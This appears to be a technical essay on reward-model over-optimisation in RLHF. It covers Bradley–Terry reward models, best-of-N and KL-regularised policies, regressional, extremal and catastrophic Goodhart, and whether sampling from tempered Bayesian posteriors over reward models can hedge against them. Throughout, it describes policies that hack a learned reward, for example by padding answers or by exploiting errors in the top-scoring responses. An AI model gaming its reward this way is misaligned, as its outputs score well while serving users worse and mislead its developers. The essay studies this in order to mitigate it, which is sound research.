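# Tempered posteriors over reward models and over-optimisation in RLHF

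## Reward models, over-optimisation and Bayesian posteriors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a person or another AI system reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. They then train a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model (called the "policy") so that its responses score higher.

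RLHF uses comparisons because helpfulness and tone have no formula, and because annotators find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and developers train the model on the result. Liu and colleagues treat these verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a checker usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

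A reward model is estimated from finite data, and a policy optimised strongly against it tends to find responses that the model scores too highly. One proposed way to guard against this, taken from Bayesian statistics, is to keep a probability distribution over all the reward models that fit the comparisons reasonably well and train the policy against draws from that distribution.

### From comparisons to scores

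Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\{-[r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)]\}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The likelihood of the data under $\theta$ is the product of these probabilities over all $n$ recorded comparisons, and training searches for the $\theta$ that maximises it. The network is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

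The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score, or a different constant for each prompt, leaves the likelihood unchanged. The comparisons therefore carry no information about the absolute level of a score, so a 2 on one prompt can't be compared with a 3 on another. Doubling every score does change the likelihood, because a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2 and the predicted probability rises from 73% to 88%.

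### What the policy does with the scores

The standard training objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of how much likelier the policy makes them than the reference does. It is zero when the two models agree. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the price per unit. This problem has an exact solution:

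$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\}$$

If the reference model produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy produces the better-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta=0.1$. The likelihood doesn't determine the constant that can be added to every score for a prompt, but this doesn't affect the optimal policy because the constant cancels in the normalisation. In practice, developers approach this optimum with gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which moves the policy in small steps.

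The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) develops this interpretation and treats $\beta$ as the temperature of a distribution over responses. That distribution is conditional on a single reward model. A distribution over the parameters $\theta$ is separate and has its own temperature, $T$.

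A simpler way to optimise leaves the policy's weights alone. Best-of-N draws $N$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its standard KL formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

and the derivation is short. Describe each response by the fraction $u$ of reference responses that score below it. A single draw has $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, while the best of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ under that density, and since $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, the formula follows. It grows slowly: 1.8 nats (units of natural logarithm) at $N=16$, 5.9 at $N=1{,}000$ and 10 at $N=60{,}000$.

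*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and can be far too high. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however large $N$ is. The formula is accurate when no response is likely to turn up twice among the $N$ draws, which is usually the case for long free-form text.

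### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward (the learned score) while the gold reward (the trusted score used to judge the result) stalls or falls. It is also called Goodharting or reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, calling two reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. They proved that when every randomised policy is available, any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. Optimising almost any proxy could therefore lower the gold reward, but whether this happens in a given training run is an empirical question.

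Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurement of over-optimisation that later work builds on. Human labels cost too much for hundreds of data points, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

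With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the measure of distance travelled, and $a$ and $b$ as fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, at a height of $a^2/4b$; the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The best-of-N form is better supported. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $N=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right for very small $d$.

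These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

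Larger reward models did better, with $b$, the coefficient behind the downturn, shrinking smoothly and roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much new data helped substantially. A KL penalty during PPO did not increase gold reward at a given KL distance and acted like early stopping. The three researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The policies are old GPT-3 models, but later work reports a similar pattern. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, degrades in a similar way at high KL.

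*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for best-of-N and some related methods, the expected gold reward has at most one turning point. This follows because raising $N$ shifts weight from proxy ranks below a single cut-off to ranks above it. Let $g(u)$ be the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank $u$. The expected gold reward can rise and then fall only if $g$ increases among the lowest-scoring responses and decreases among the highest-scoring ones. If $g$ increases at both ends, drawing more responses never lowers the expected gold reward. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four possible outcomes.

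A reward-model error confined mostly to the top-scoring responses is enough to cause over-optimisation. Suppose a response at proxy rank $u$, scaled from 0 to 1, has gold reward $g(u)=u-\tfrac12u^{50}$. Gold reward then tracks proxy rank almost perfectly over the bottom 95% of responses and drops sharply near the very top. If the response with the highest proxy reward is chosen from $N$ draws, its expected gold reward is $\frac{N}{N+1}-\frac{N}{2(N+50)}$. This is 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.83 with 11 draws, and falls to 0.66 at 100 draws and 0.52 at 1,000. By then nearly all the benefit of selection is gone, though testing the reward model on ordinary pairs would hardly have revealed the flaw.

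In the end conditions for a rise and fall, $N$ is a real number that can shrink towards zero, so the peak may lie below $N=1$. For example, if gold reward rises only over the lowest tenth of proxy ranks and falls linearly after that, the conditions hold, but even a second draw lowers the expected gold reward.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) clarified how the peak moves with the amount of data. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Assuming Gaussian rewards, they derived that the attainable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log n, K)}$, where $K$ is the KL budget. For the smallest proxy, the measured peaks fitted $\sqrt{\log n}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt n$ and 0.571 for $n$. Since $\log n$ fitted almost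 as well, at 0.990, the results for that proxy show that the peak grows very slowly but do not determine the exact form. The results for the larger proxies favour $\sqrt{\log n}$.

The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with $\log n$, which gives a rate but does not locate the peak in gold reward. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that locates the peak, but it needs gold scores for a sample of responses, and a developer may have few or none. A hedge that uses only the comparisons would therefore be useful.

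### A distribution over reward models

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over $\theta$ that expresses what seems plausible before any data. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ once the data are in:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{comparisons}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{winner}_i \text{ beats loser}_i \mid \theta)$$

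A reward with two features makes the terms concrete. Let $\phi_1$ count the relevant facts in a response and $\phi_2$ measure its length, each in some convenient unit, and let $r_\theta=\theta_1\phi_1+\theta_2\phi_2$. Fitting $\theta$ then amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features. As a prior, give $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Now suppose that annotators made ten comparisons, and that each time the winner had one more unit of facts and also one more unit of length. The likelihood is

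$$\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1+\theta_2)}}\right]^{10}$$

The likelihood keeps rising as $\theta_1+\theta_2$ grows, so without a prior no best fit exists. With the prior, the most probable setting, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is $(1.06, 1.06)$. A normal prior has the same effect here as a penalty on the squared size of the weights, a standard equivalence that the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) sets out. Ordinary training with such a penalty therefore amounts to MAP estimation. The posterior mean, the average of $\theta$ over the whole posterior, is slightly higher at $(1.15, 1.15)$ because the posterior has a longer tail towards large weights.

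The two estimates are close, and neither shows that the data constrain only the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The standard deviation of the sum drops from 1.41 to 0.86, but the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41, because facts and length always rose together and no comparison could separate their effects.

A policy can vary facts and length separately. It can add one unit of each, which the MAP estimate scores at 2.13, or three units of length alone, which it scores at 3.19, so a policy trained on the MAP estimate pads. The posterior-mean reward, which is the average score over all reward models in the posterior, also favours padding, with 3.44 for the padded response and 2.30 for the informative one. But about 30% of single draws from the posterior rank the informative response first, and about 8% give length a negative weight. If the true weights are 0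 for length and 2.3 for facts, the ten comparisons are exactly as likely as under the posterior mean, but padding adds no true reward.

Drawing such samples is routine for small models. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) applies it to robot trajectories, using a sigmoid likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that visit each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses the same method to infer how much weight a particular user puts on each of several reward dimensions. In both, the sampler explores a vector of feature weights, whereas a reward model for a chatbot has hundreds of millions of parameters or more.

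Aouad and colleagues use the posterior mean as the proxy in half of their proof, because any policy chosen on the basis of the comparisons then earns, on average, exactly the gold reward that the proxy predicts. This guarantee holds if the prior and the likelihood are the true ones, but nobody has the true prior for a large network. Practitioners can adjust a posterior they do not fully trust by changing its temperature $T$, which enters through an exponent $1/T$. The posterior sharpens when $T$ is below 1 and widens when $T$ is above 1. Does drawing $\theta$ from a posterior at some temperature, instead of using the single best fit, limit what a policy can exploit?

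## Why optimising one estimated reward exploits its errors

The case for a hedge starts with *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a decision analysis paper about an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options the analyst overrated as well as options that are good.

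*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook example in which three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, which is entirely error, and with 30 options it averages about 2. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect in policy learning, where optimisation can exploit a fitted model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

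### The argument for the posterior mean

A policy trained on a reward model is in the same position as the analyst. Each response $y$ has a gold reward $V(y)$ and a proxy reward $U(y)$, and the error is $X(y)=U(y)-V(y)$.

1. The proxy has errors. A finite set of comparisons leaves $X(y)$ different from zero for many responses, even if it averages zero over all the datasets that annotators might have produced.
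2. Optimisation selects responses whose errors are positive. For a response fixed in advance, $\mathbb{E}[U(y)]=\mathbb{E}[V(y)]$. For the response $\hat y$ that maximises $U$, the expected proxy reward exceeds the expected gold reward, because the choice of $\hat y$ depends on the errors.
3. A correct posterior mean already discounts those errors. The quantity $m(y)=\mathbb{E}[V(y)\mid\text{data}]$ averages over every gold reward compatible with the data, including those under which a high score was luck.
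4. Optimising $m$ therefore brings no expected disappointment. Given the data, the maximiser $y_m$ is a fixed response, so $\mathbb{E}[V(y_m)\mid\text{data}]=m(y_m)$.

The last step works because a posterior mean is right on average for a given set of data, and optimisation selects the policy after the data are in. The posterior mean therefore stays right on average once the policy is selected. An unbiased proxy does not, because its average holds the gold reward fixed rather than the data. The *AISC team report* (2023), written by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, sets out this derivation.

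The guarantee holds on average over the gold rewards that are possible under the posterior. For a particular gold reward, the result can still be worse than expected, as in the earlier example where the posterior mean was higher for padded responses.

### Equal and unequal errors

Suppose the gold rewards of 100 candidate responses follow a standard normal distribution and the reward model adds an independent error, also standard normal. The proxy rewards then have variance 2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of the 100 has a proxy reward of about $2.51\times\sqrt2=3.55$. Its average gold reward follows from a formula that Gao and colleagues derive for a normal gold reward with independent normal noise:

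$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\mathbb{E}[V]+(u-\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the selected response has a gold reward of about 1.77. A developer who could select on the gold reward itself would get 2.51.

Each candidate's posterior mean is half its score. Halving all the scores doesn't change their order, so best-of-N still picks the same response. The correction changes only how much reward the developer expects from that response.

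The correction does matter for a policy with a KL penalty, because the policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. With the same distributions, a policy trained on the raw proxy gains $1/\beta$ in gold reward and moves $1/\beta^2$ nats from the reference model. The KL penalty is $\beta$ times that distance, which cancels the whole gain. A policy trained on the posterior mean gains $1/(2\beta)$ and incurs a penalty of $1/(4\beta)$, leaving a net benefit of $1/(4\beta)$, half of what training on the gold reward would achieve.

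When error variance differs between responses, ranking them by posterior mean can give a different order from ranking them by score. For example, if two responses score 2 and 3 with known error variances of 0.1 and 4, and the prior on each true reward has mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior means are $2/1.1=1.82$ and $3/5=0.6$. The response with the lower score is therefore the better choice, and the noisier one would need a score above about 9 to overtake it. The noisier response still has about a 10% chance of having the higher true reward.

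The argument for sampling reward models depends mainly on this case. A single best-fit model gives each response a score but no estimate of that score's error variance, which the spread of scores among models drawn from a posterior might provide.

The argument also depends on averaging the reward itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ instead, which seems natural if one treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. The effective reward becomes $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which for a normal posterior equals $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty raises the score. In the example above, the posterior variances are 0.09 and 0.8. At $\beta=0.2$ the effective rewards are 2.05 and 2.6, so the noisy response again scores higher. Pessimistic rewards instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which lowers the score.

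### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call "regressional Goodhart" in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the learned relation was a simplification that worked only over the observed range, or because the relation itself changes. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Their taxonomy also includes causal Goodhart, which involves interventions, and adversarial Goodhart, which involves other agents.

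Regressional Goodhart with normal noise makes a policy worse than predicted, but never makes further optimisation harmful. In the first example, the best of 10,000 candidates has a proxy reward of 5.45 and a gold reward of 2.72, which is still higher than the gold reward of the best of 100. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which this effect cannot explain, and they expect the main cause was extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops improving them.

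"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the lower initial slope $a$ of its fitted curves to regressional Goodhart, and most of the downturn coefficient $b$ to extremal Goodhart. It also calculates the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons at $k$ evenly spaced points during reinforcement learning. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up to $d$, retraining raises the final gold reward by $b\,d\log k$ but does not change the loss from regressional Goodhart.

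A posterior mean can correct an extremal error only if the prior gives some weight to rewards under which the relation breaks down. For length, some of the sampled reward models would have to stop rewarding padding at some point. A linear reward with a fixed weight on length cannot represent this, however wide the posterior is.

A fall in true reward is common outside language models too, though far from universal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) optimised proxies in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, and true reward fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In these environments, a policy's reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, and the achievable frequencies form a polytope. Optimisation moves the policy along the polytope's edges, and at some corner the proxy and the true reward may increase along different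 edges. The paper used randomly generated rewards, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for learned reward models.

### How the loss depends on the KL coefficient

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the cost of using a proxy. Let $\pi_V$ be the optimal policy for the gold reward and $\pi_U$ the optimal policy for the proxy, both at the same $\beta$. For any prompt,

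$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_V}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_U}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(V,\;\frac{e^{V/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{V/\beta}]}\left(1-\frac{e^{X/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_V}[e^{X/\beta}]}\right)\right)$$

where the covariance and the unmarked expectation are over responses from the reference model. The first fraction is the factor by which the gold-trained policy makes a response more or less likely than the reference model does. The proxy-trained policy multiplies this by a further factor proportional to $e^{X/\beta}$, where $X$ is the error, or "preference residual". Halving $\beta$ squares that exponential.

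The loss is large when the responses with the largest positive errors are poor. If errors are unrelated to gold reward, the covariance is zero, and the proxy-trained policy reaches the same gold reward as a gold-trained policy at the same $\beta$, but with a larger KL divergence from the reference model. In the first example, it moved twice as far from the reference model as a gold-trained policy would have.

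The loss can appear abruptly. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 are worth 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, while one in 1,000 is worth 0 but the model scores it 2. An optimal policy for this proxy produces the worthless response 0.3% of the time at $\beta=1$, 13% at $\beta=0.2$ and 96% at $\beta=0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially, but in this example only the weight on the error does. The loss levels off at 1 because the gold reward cannot fall below 0.

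The same weighting makes errors among high-scoring responses matter most, as in the earlier best-of-N example. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the proxy as a distorted version of the gold reward. In this model, a proxy that correctly ranks only the top 10% of responses brings the policy close to the best attainable win rate at moderate KL. The damage from errors at the top is also limited. If the proxy reverses the order of the top 10% and gets everything else right, even unlimited optimisation ends at the 90th percentile of gold reward. Real reward models can do worse because they can give a top score to a terrible response.

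### Heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty can limit such errors depends on how often extreme ones occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

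Their construction raises the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, so those scores contribute at least $c$ to the average. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly $c/t$ times the log of the factor by which that probability increased. With a heavy tail, this log grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence tends to zero as $t$ grows. For instance, suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ under the reference model, and let $c=10$. At $t=10{,}000$, the policy produces such scores one time in 1,000, and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats, but these scores still contribute at least 10 to the average. If the extreme scores come from errors and the gold reward is light-tailed, the policy's gold reward stays near that of the reference model. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

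*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence keeps the expected proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the log of the average squared probability ratio under the reference model, so it penalises large ratios much more than KL divergence does. In the example above, it rises from 14 nats at $t=10{,}000$ to 18 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, while the KL divergence falls.

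Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling). Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences from a chat model were close to normal, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

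Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering $\beta$ raises the expected gold reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit. Independence makes this plausible, because the policy's weighting $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into a factor for the gold reward $V$ and a factor for the error $X$, and the first is the same factor that training on the gold reward would give. Yet Gao and colleagues observed gold reward falling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and gold reward are dependent. Responses that trigger large errors would then also tend to have features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

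Their counterexample uses only normal distributions. The gold reward is standard normal. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise the error is zero. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of gold reward. Yet a score of 10 almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because a gold reward of 10 is far rarer than an error that large. The average gold reward of responses scoring above a threshold is 0.74 for a threshold of 1 and 0.32 for a threshold of 4. As the threshold grows, this average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre responses with gold rewards near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. With either limit, average gold reward falls over an ordinary range of thresholds and doesn't grow without limit, as it would if the error were independent of the gold reward.

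Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined dependence more generally. For jointly normal value and error, with variances $v$ and $s$ and covariance $k$, the average gold reward of responses scoring above a high threshold $t$ approaches

$$\frac{v+k}{v+s+2k}\,t$$

They assume that the gold reward varies more than the error, which makes the numerator positive, so the gold reward keeps rising. Without that assumption, the numerator can be negative. With $v=1$, $s=4$ and $k=-1.5$, the gold reward falls by a quarter of a point for every point the threshold rises, even though nothing is heavy-tailed. They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the gold reward is small. In that example, selection drives the gold reward down to its minimum.

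### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

A correct posterior would account for all of this, including heavy tails and dependence. The main objection to the hedge is that no one has a correct posterior. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argued that if a roughly right reward function is unsafe to optimise hard, a weighted mixture of such functions should be unsafe too, since the mixture is also a roughly right function. A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues is consistent with this argument. It shows that as a developer averages more independently trained reward models, the result approaches training on their common mean, whether or not that mean is correct.

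Bayesian guarantees usually assume "realizability", which means that one of the hypotheses is true. For a reward model, this requires some setting of the parameters to reproduce what people want. Demski doubts that this holds, or that people's preferences amount to a single function. He finds calibration more promising, meaning that shifting all estimates of a given size up or down would not systematically improve them. Calibration deals with much of regressional Goodhart but helps little with extremal Goodhart, because a learner becomes calibrated through experience and has little experience of extreme values.

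Averaging over a broad posterior can also favour a response that is bad under the true reward function. Suppose the true function has a weight of 0.4 and its rivals share the other 0.6. A response that scores −1 under the true function and +1 under every rival has a mean of 0.2, so it beats a response that scores 0 under all of them. Demski concludes that in the worst case only a weight above one half guarantees that the true function affects the choice. Stuart Armstrong, whose case for Bayesian uncertainty Demski was answering, replied that this holds only if the true function is roughly linear. If losing something essential lowers the true reward by 10 points instead of 1, the mean drops to −3.4 and the response that scores 0 is chosen instead. Demski accepted that further assumptions could help, and suggested that plausible hypotheses should overlap because they all have to fit the same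 data.

The *AISC team report* objects that the agent cannot compute the posterior mean $m(y)$. It has only an estimate $\hat m(y)$, based on a chosen prior and an approximate calculation. Maximising $\hat m$ selects responses for which $\hat m$ is too high, just as maximising $U$ selects responses for which $U$ is too high. The report calls this a "second-level Goodhart's law". Putting a further distribution over possible posteriors only moves the problem to a third level. In the report's simulation, scores track true value closely for some actions and are mostly noise for others. An agent that knows which are which can avoid the actions with noisy scores. If it treats all actions alike, true value declines at the highest scores.

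The reply is that the remaining gap may be smaller. Demski allows that a mixture might withstand more optimisation before it fails, though he sees that as a difference of degree, and the AI Safety Camp team hopes that an estimated posterior leaves "less of a gap" to bridge. Neither measured the gap, but the earlier examples suggest when the hope is reasonable. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose the developer believes the error variance is 0.5 when it is really 1. The selected response has an estimated posterior mean of 2.36 and a true worth of 1.77, a disappointment of 0.59. Someone who trusts the raw score would face a disappointment of 1.77.

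If two responses differ in reliability but a developer wrongly assumes an error variance of 0.1 for both, their posterior means are 1.82 and 2.73. The developer therefore selects the noisier response, which is worth 0.6 on average, 2.13 less than estimated. This gap is only slightly smaller than the 2.4 that would have resulted from using the raw score. Raising the temperature of the likelihood would not help here, because it multiplies both assumed variances by the same factor and the noisier response still has the higher posterior mean.

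## The temperature of a posterior, and which value predicts best

A temperature can apply to the whole posterior or to the likelihood alone. Write $L(\theta)$ for the likelihood of all $n$ comparisons. Full tempering raises both prior and likelihood to the power $1/T$, while likelihood tempering leaves the prior as it is:

$$p_T^{\text{full}}(\theta)\propto\left[p(\theta)\,L(\theta)\right]^{1/T},\qquad p_T^{\text{lik}}(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\,L(\theta)^{1/T}$$

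Both give the ordinary posterior at $T=1$. The posterior is cold when $T$ is below 1 and warm when it is above 1.

As $T$ falls to 0, full tempering concentrates the posterior on the MAP estimate, and likelihood tempering concentrates it on the best fit to the data, whatever the prior. In the earlier example with ten unanimous comparisons, the weights would grow without limit under likelihood tempering. As $T$ goes to infinity, likelihood tempering returns to the prior. Full tempering spreads the posterior evenly over the parameter space, and if that space is unbounded, the limit isn't a probability distribution.

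An example with a single parameter shows how full tempering differs from likelihood tempering. Let the prior be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the data have mean 1 and precision 4, where precision is one over the variance. Precisions add, so the ordinary posterior has precision 5, variance 0.2 and mean $4/5=0.8$. Full tempering divides both precisions by $T$, so the relative weights of the prior and the data stay the same. Likelihood tempering divides only the precision of the data, so the prior gets more weight as $T$ rises.

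| $T$ | Full: mean | Full: variance | Likelihood: mean | Likelihood: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The same pattern holds in larger Gaussian models. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) shows that fully tempering a Gaussian process, which is a normal distribution over functions, keeps the predicted mean and multiplies the variance by $T$. For likelihood tempering, *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) uses linear regression with a standard normal prior. The posterior mean is then the ridge regression estimate, with a penalty of $T/n$ on the squared size of the weights. Raising $T$ from 1 to 4 makes that penalty four times as strong.

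Likelihood tempering raises each comparison's factor in the likelihood to the power $1/T$, so each comparison counts as $1/T$ of one. At $T=4$, 20,000 comparisons give the same posterior as 5,000 with the same mix of outcomes would give at $T=1$. At $T=1/4$, each comparison counts four times. Full tempering reweights the comparisons in the same way but also raises the prior to the power $1/T$, which turns a normal prior into one with $T$ times the variance.

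This matters most where the data are uninformative. In the example with facts and length, likelihood tempering at $T=2$ lowers the MAP estimate from $(1.06, 1.06)$ to $(0.82, 0.82)$, as if annotators had made only five comparisons. The difference between the two weights, which no comparison tested, keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41 at every $T$. Full tempering at $T=2$ instead leaves the MAP estimate unchanged and raises the standard deviation of the difference to 2.

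Names and symbols vary between papers. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, lists "tempered", "fractional" and "power" posterior as names for likelihood tempering, and calls the exponent a learning rate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, call the exponent the temperature. Here $T$ is the reciprocal of the exponent, so a high temperature in their paper is a low $T$, or a cold posterior. An exponent of 0.4, for example, corresponds to $T=2.5$.

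### Other quantities called temperature

The posterior temperature $T$ sets which reward models count as plausible before anyone trains a policy, while the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how sharply the optimal policy favours the responses that a given reward model scores highly.

A language model also has a sampling temperature, which divides the scores of the candidate next words before the model draws one. It changes the text a trained model produces but not the model's parameters. Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, study a generative model with both kinds of temperature and warn against confusing them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a third kind, which sets how strongly selection from $k$ finished responses favours a high reward. Selection is almost random at very high temperatures and amplifies the mismatch between the reward and the truth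 at very low ones, and the error is smallest in between.

The noise scale $s$ of the Bradley–Terry model is easier to confuse with $T$. It divides the score gap $\Delta$, so the response with the higher score wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/s})$. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 75% of the time. The best-fitting gap is $\log 3=1.10$ at $s=1$ and 2.20 at $s=2$. Tempering the likelihood at $T=2$ with $s=1$ leaves the best-fitting gap at 1.10 but widens the uncertainty around it. Ignoring the prior, a developer can undo a change in $s$ by changing $\beta$ in proportion, as with any rescaling of the scores. Changing $\beta$ cannot reproduce the wider spread of reward models that tempering produces.

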